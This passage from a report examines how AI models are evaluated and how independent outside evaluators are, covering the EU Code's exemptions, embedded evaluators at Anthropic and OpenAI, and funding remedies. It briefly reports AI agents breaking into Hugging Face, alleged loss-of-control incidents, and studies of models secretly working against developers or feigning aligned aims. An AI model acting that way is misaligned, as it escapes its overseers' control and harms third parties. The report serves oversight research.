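The Code also asks companies to give their teams enough access, information, computing power and staff to do the job. It describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. This would be enough for many automated tests but not for a trial like the biology study, which ran from June to August. A company that treated the minimum as its normal schedule could therefore choose tests without human participants.

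### When a company needs an outside evaluator

The Code also requires companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. The outsiders must have significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The company must give them the same kind of access and resources as its own team, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

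The requirement for experience favours established testers. A newcomer can practise on open models, but may struggle to get experience with the restricted versions that companies give to evaluators. An organisation can combine people with different skills, so a group of virologists could hire an engineer who has tested models before. Hiring one would be harder for a small group in a country with few such engineers.

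There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one that reached the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or one whose risks the company has fully assessed and judged acceptable. The company must meet three conditions to use this exception:

- It can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
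- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no difference between the two models that could reasonably lead to a material increase in the risk.

So a benchmark score can help decide whether anyone outside the company evaluates a model. The company chooses the benchmarks and the set-up, and set-ups can change scores enormously, as the two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra show. A poor set-up could make a more capable model look no better than its predecessor. The Code reduces this danger by requiring the company to follow the Code's general rules for evaluations when it runs the benchmarks, add a safety margin for measurement error and meet the other two conditions. Even so, the company's own employees run the tests that could trigger an outside evaluation, which the company would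 prefer to avoid.

The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified outside evaluators and fails to appoint any. It has to start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still finds nobody, it can proceed, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't set a minimum fee for evaluators, so a company might offer too little to attract applicants. Publishing the fee, the contract terms and the number of applicants would help outsiders tell a real shortage of evaluators from an unattractive offer.

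The detailed requirements for outside evaluators are still in development. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) gave applicants nine days to respond. The Commission planned to select people with experience of high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, a strong record of writing on AI governance, or both.

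These people know which requirements are practical, but many could also benefit from rules that favour their own kind of experience. A virologist who had never evaluated a model, or someone who works with scam victims, would have had little chance of being selected. The Commission held a consultation on the separate rules for its own evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A similar consultation on the qualifications of outside evaluators would let excluded groups object before the requirements are settled.

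### The British and American institutes

UK AISI is an example of the first arrangement in Thurnherr and colleagues' table, a state institute that writes its own tests. It says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are. Since November 2023, its team has grown into one of the largest of its kind.

The American counterpart is part of NIST. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) reports that evaluations remained central to its work, but its purpose changed. The old institute described its mission as identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of advanced AI, while the department called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government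 wanted evaluations to address national security and also to check that models protect free speech and reflect American values. Someone has to define those values before evaluators can test for them, and engineering training offers little help in defining them.

Institutes like these can inform regulation but don't regulate. They influence other evaluators mainly through tools and advice. For example, the British institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests, which includes many public benchmarks. Small organisations can use it instead of building their own software, but the included benchmarks are easier to run than others, so an evaluator in a hurry may choose one that doesn't fit the question very well.

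### What the international guidance leaves out

Both institutes belong to a network with eight other members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, joined by people from industry and civil society. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators at the same time. The guidance recommends keeping the items for the final score separate from those used to tune the prompts. Its scope is limited to what its title calls *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

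The guide applies to existing tests that software can mark. It advises evaluators to begin with small runs to catch errors, and to keep full records of what the model did. The glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister get their experiments and draft reports approved before they start work on the model, so they can't quietly change the research question after seeing the results.

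The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first. The guide excludes red teaming, uplift studies and assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level, all of which depend heavily on human participants or subject experts. It also only partly covers agents. A group that followed the guide perfectly could run the 200 tenancy-law questions well, but would get little help with the advisers' conversations. The network says it may cover the missing methods later and plans to focus particularly on agents next.

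The guide also doesn't specify who is qualified to be an evaluator. This keeps the field open to newcomers, but a customer can't tell from the guide whether an organisation is competent. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments accredit evaluators as an official endorsement, while still allowing unaccredited ones to work. A small charity could publish tests without accreditation, and a regulator could require it for tests of weapons knowledge. They also suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators and temporarily take on their legal liability, two burdens that large organisations can bear more easily than small ones.

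Three members of the network published advice on questions the guide doesn't cover. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with a quick test and continue only if it finds something. Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as possible but withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or train a model on the test. Singapore's institute explains how to test a complete product in a realistic setting instead of the model alone. For the tenancy charity, this would mean testing the chatbot that tenants use, including its instructions and its links to legal documents.

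### Are evaluations taking the place of standards?

Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and governments treat AI evaluations as standards, although the evaluations haven't gone through the process that gives standards their authority. NIST defines a documentary standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised organisation. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has rules for voting, balancing the groups represented and dealing with objections. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. With AI, a company or research group often publishes a test first, and others then treat a good score as evidence that the model is safe or capable enough.

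This matters because a test includes decisions about whose interests count. The network's guide mentions a hiring tool that could be designed either to find as many strong candidates as possible or to avoid shortlisting weak ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are strong candidates.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| People shortlisted | 60 | 180 |
| Strong candidates shortlisted | 54 | 90 |
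| Share of the shortlist that is strong (precision) | 90% | 50% |
| Share of strong candidates found (recall) | 54% | 90% |
| Strong candidates rejected | 46 | 10 |

An employer with little time for interviews might prefer tool A for its precision, while a strong applicant would prefer tool B because it is much less likely to reject her. Both scores are correct, and technical skill can't determine which should count more. The guide tells evaluators to consider business and policy objectives but doesn't mention asking the applicants. A standards committee with balanced membership would at least have to hear from them.

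Abdu and Jacobs also argue that treating tests as standards gives AI specialists authority over subjects they may know little about. A company that publishes tests of child safety, bias and election misinformation can appear to be an expert in all three. It can also choose the tests that suit it, because no one has agreed which test is right and different tests can give conflicting results. Bias tests, for example, sometimes rank models in opposite orders.

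Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on public statements, such as OpenAI's claim to be "leading the way in safety". These show how companies want others to see their tests, but not how often officials accept a test as if it were a standard. Some of the statements also support the argument less well than Abdu and Jacobs suggest. For example, they interpret testimony to the US Senate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a case for delaying regulation. In the passage they quote, he says that the science of testing AI is much less developed than that of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asks for money to improve it, which someone who wanted strict regulation soon could also say.

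Official documents would be better evidence, and the EU's Code provides some for both sides. It requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which is much stricter than accepting whatever score a company publishes. But it also lets benchmark scores count toward exempting a model from outside evaluation, without naming the benchmarks or requiring anyone to agree on them first. To find out how common this is, researchers could collect regulators' decisions that cite a test score and check who chose the test, whether affected people had a say, and whether a different reasonable test would have changed the decision.

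The main objection to formal standards is that they take too long. Thurnherr and colleagues expect this too, and suggest that governments publish guidelines in the meantime on which risks and abilities evaluators should test. Their concern is reasonable, because models improved so quickly on Humanity's Last Exam that a committee that spent three years choosing such questions might finish with a test every leading model could pass. From around the 1980s, small groups of companies began writing technical standards faster, without the usual wide consultation, but they represented a narrower set of interests.

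Speed matters much more for the test items than for the definition of what they should measure. A committee of tenants, landlords, advisers and engineers could agree that good tenancy advice includes asking about missing facts, and that definition would probably still be sound in ten years. Test writers could then replace the items every few months without renegotiating the definition. For a new danger, such as a model's unexpected ability to attack computer systems, a government may not have time to convene a committee first. It could issue a temporary guideline with an expiry date and require wider consultation before renewing it.

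Abdu and Jacobs don't think turning evaluations into standards would be enough. Large companies can also dominate standards committees, by paying for the research or filling the seats, and can push for complicated rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A formal standard written this way might be worse than an ordinary benchmark, because people would trust it more. Abdu and Jacobs want governments to agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and to make sure the public's interests are represented in writing both. A tenants' representative on the committee would also need time, pay and independent technical advice, or the companies' engineers could win every argument about what can be measured.

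## How independent are evaluators of the companies they test?

An AI company that hires an outside evaluator can still influence the result in at least five ways. An evaluator may be free of one kind of influence but not another.

| Part of independence | How the company could influence the result |
|---|---|
| Who pays | The evaluator softens a report because it wants the next contract |
| Who grants access | The company withholds the records that would show a fault, or ends the arrangement |
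| Who chooses the questions | The evaluator gives a careful answer to a question that was never likely to embarrass the company |
| Who controls publication | The company removes a finding, or the evidence for it |
| Where staff come from and go next | Evaluators own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to work there |

Housing advisers who tested the tenancy model with their charity's own money would not risk losing a contract with its developer, but the developer could still close their account. OpenAI's deal with Epoch AI over FrontierMath raised two of these concerns about independence, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and received some of its math questions.

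### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the attack. That behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

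OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's.

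On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's (SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). This work goes beyond capability evaluation, but many of the same organisations do both, and they depend on the companies in the same ways.

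Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has over it. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, since a bank can't remove its supervisor. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

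### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners, having set up a joint group in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's Claude models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy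 AI*. Accenture therefore buys from Anthropic, sells services that rely on its models, and is now paid by Anthropic to evaluate them. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture's consultants would have to explain it to their clients.

Accenture also has reasons to be strict. A firm that installs Claude in clients' businesses would rather find a fault before the clients do. Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, so it could survive losing either. But these incentives mainly concern faults that would affect business customers, and they give Accenture less reason to report that Anthropic had broken a promise about how it trains models.

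On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators in a published letter. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions: AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't do other significant business with them, and its pay shouldn't depend on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

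The condition on pay is easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million a year, and the evaluator expects a 90% chance of renewal after a mild report but only 60% after a harsh one. Nothing in the contract links the fee to the findings, yet the harsh report has an expected cost of $600,000 in the following year. In general:

expected cost of a harsh report = *V* × (*p*<sub>mild</sub> − *p*<sub>harsh</sub>)

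*V* is the value of the next contract, and each *p* is the chance of getting it. Removing the pressure requires making the two chances equal, for example by agreeing on a long contract in advance or letting someone other than the company decide on renewal.

### The White House accord and three dismissals

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The answers largely determine whether an evaluator is independent.

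At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. KJZZ reports that the stated reason for Wang's dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She answered that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

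OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company's public statement was no more specific. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

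The public evidence can't settle who is right, because the researchers describe private meetings and OpenAI hasn't published its investigation. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since OpenAI could have sincerely believed that Korbak's contact with METR broke its rules. But in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

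What OpenAI's remaining staff believe about the dismissals may matter more to an evaluator than what actually happened. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. But an engineer who had read only OpenAI's own statements would still have known that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, though not exactly what they had done. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first.

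### METR's terms at Anthropic

In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more flexible. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

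Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories but can't veto METR's conclusions on risks, incidents or company practices. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

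For its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public can't see, so readers know where they have to trust METR. They can't check whether it judged that evidence correctly.

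Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has the lowest, though Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. Someone who reads that a report was "reviewed by independent experts" would need to know which level of access those experts had.

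### OpenAI's agreements in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collected the terms.

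| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to, and may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
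| Transluce (six weeks) | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, and no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend.)

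Outside assessors' access to OpenAI is well short of what Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

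Weeks after the dismissals, the rule on conversations is probably the most damaging. No one can report something awkward without OpenAI's knowledge. The rule also lets Apollo publish what it learns from approved staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

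The terms also include some real protections. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they might make the company look bad. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Mother Jones, the most critical of these sources and one whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. That is a fair standard, but the assessors could still find serious faults under these terms. The reports will be easier to judge if each lists what the assessors asked for and didn't get.

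The choice of questions has received less attention than evaluators' access. OpenAI describes its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods, though it coordinated the subjects, such as hacking and deception. For embedded work, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's safety claims. A precise claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is much easier to test than a general promise to be careful. But a company can leave out a claim that it expects to fail the test. As thezvi points out, none of the four November projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's description of the job. Evaluators should be able to add at least one claim of their own.

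### The case for controlled access

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information from outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it can share parts after an internal check if a risk assessment requires them.

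Evaluators can also have security problems. In a blog post, METR described two incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit holding secrets from several AI companies would be an attractive target.

These concerns justify making evaluators work on company hardware, redacting technical details and requiring confidentiality agreements. They are a weaker reason for letting the company choose whom evaluators interview, since an evaluator who has signed such an agreement could hear the same secrets from an approved employee. They also don't justify a veto over conclusions, since an evaluator can tell the public that the safeguards failed in a third of tests without revealing how to defeat them.

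Redactions are hardest to judge when the secret information is also evidence about a risk. A source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can complain about a redaction, but the public cannot tell whether the complaint is justified. A third party that both sides trust, such as a state institute with security clearance, could rule on disputed redactions.

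### Following the money

METR reported on its blog that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to AFP, METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to use its own money for embedded work. However, the older METR post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says companies had given it non-public access and free computing credits for evaluation research.

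Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest a combined total of at least $2 billion over five years, or an average of at least $400 million a year. METR's commitments equal about two months of that spending. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because METR may spread its money over several years and the $2 billion is meant to build capacity rather than pay for reports. Still, METR has fewer commercial ties to Anthropic and will probably remain the much smaller evaluator.

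METR refuses payment from the AI companies it evaluates, so it has no contract to lose, but a company could still put pressure on it by threatening to end its access. METR's donors fund risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things, and METR can't do much of that work without the companies' cooperation. An evaluator's donors can also give people reason to doubt its independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

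Financial auditing has the longest history of inspectors being paid by the companies they inspect. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research showing that financial auditors' dependence on clients systematically biases findings in management's favour. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. One scandal can't show how often this happens, but Andersen, like Accenture, had consulting business that an unwelcome finding could endanger.

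Dependence might distort AI evaluations even more than financial audits. Accountants have shared rules, so another accountant can check whether an auditor applied them. AI evaluators have few such rules, so a lenient choice of prompt or harness can look like an ordinary technical decision. But rivals and thousands of users can test a released model themselves, which gives evaluators a reason not to publish a capability score that others could easily disprove. Outsiders can't do this for unreleased models or internal records, which are mostly what embedded evaluators work on.

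### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The company doesn't pay its evaluator | The company still grants access, and donors choose which subjects to fund |
| A pooled industry fund | No company pays its own evaluator directly | The companies might control the fund together |
| State funding | The money comes from outside the industry | Ministers can change the priorities or cut the budget |
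| Accreditation | Evaluators meet common rules on competence and conflicts of interest | Somebody still has to pay them and let them in |

Philanthropy is the quickest of these options and already funds METR, but it is narrow in scope. METR plans to use its new money for areas such as autonomous capabilities and AI that speeds up its own development, and Open Philanthropy's earlier call for new benchmarks also focused on catastrophic dangers.

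Anthropic says funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund could work like the early German boiler inspections that Koivula and Tlaie describe. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Because the association also sold insurance, it could lose money if it approved a dangerous boiler. An AI fund would not have this incentive to be careful unless it also had to pay for harm.

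Who assigns the evaluators matters more than whether the money is pooled. Suppose the six companies that signed the accord each pay $20 million a year into a fund. If each company can pick its own evaluator, lenient evaluators will still get more work. If the fund instead assigns qualified evaluators by lot on three-year contracts, a harsh report doesn't reduce an evaluator's chance of getting another contract. But if the six companies also run the fund's board, they could jointly drop an evaluator they all find too strict. People from outside the industry would need a majority on the board, and the fund would have to publish its reasons for removing anyone from the list of qualified evaluators.

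State funding can solve more of the problem when a law supports it, because a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, can demand access that a nonprofit has to negotiate. Courts can demand evidence too. In the week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Unlike with Apollo, OpenAI can't choose which of its employees California's lawyers may question. But governments also have their own interests, and the US institute changed its name and purpose within months of a new administration taking office.

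Accreditation could turn the open letter's conditions into a rule, with an accrediting body checking evaluators' contracts and other business before they start. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if customers insisted on accreditation. An accrediting body funded by evaluators' fees would also have a reason to be lenient.

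A workable arrangement would probably combine public or pooled funding, evaluators assigned by someone other than the company, and a legal right of access for evaluations of the most dangerous subjects. In the meantime, evaluators could publish their funding, the questions they proposed, and every request the company refused. Publishing this would help readers see where evaluators lack independence, though it wouldn't make them independent.

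### Independence and a shared community

Evaluators can follow all the financial rules and still think like the people they are checking. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre shared with staff from some of those companies. Gyges thinks accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators may hire people who still own shares in an AI company, or who later take jobs at one they assessed. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors now cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

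Cooling-off periods can limit how much the prospect of a future job influences an evaluator, but they don't change what the evaluator knows. Suppose a company's own team misses 30 of 100 serious faults in a model. If outsiders with different knowledge also missed 30% of faults, including 30% of those the company's team had missed, 9 would remain undetected. Outsiders with the same training as the company's team might miss 80% of those 30 faults, leaving 24 undetected, even if they were completely honest.

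Nobody seems to have measured this overlap among AI evaluators, and some overlap is unavoidable. Anthropic requires evaluators to know how to assess leading models and how such assessments go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Few people outside AI research have this knowledge. All four of OpenAI's assessors are AI research organisations, which suits the questions OpenAI gave them about training and monitoring but would suit a question about medical advice or fraud much less.

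Anthropic's choice of evaluators shows that independence can conflict with breadth of expertise. Accenture has the strongest business ties to Anthropic, but it knows more than most safety researchers about how companies use AI in ordinary work. SecureBio brings specialist knowledge of biology but has the least freedom to publish. METR has the most freedom to publish, but its staff are socially close to the companies. If Anthropic judged candidates only by their conflicts of interest, it might always choose METR and never hear from people who have seen Claude agents do ordinary work, such as going through a client's accounts.

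An embedded team could keep METR's rights and add people with other expertise for particular questions. For a test of tenancy advice, a housing adviser could read the company's records of failed conversations under the same confidentiality agreement and notice the missing deposit that an engineer would overlook. The evaluator would need to pay her from its own funds and let her record a disagreement in the published report. Otherwise, her knowledge could be lost when the engineers decide what counts as a failure.
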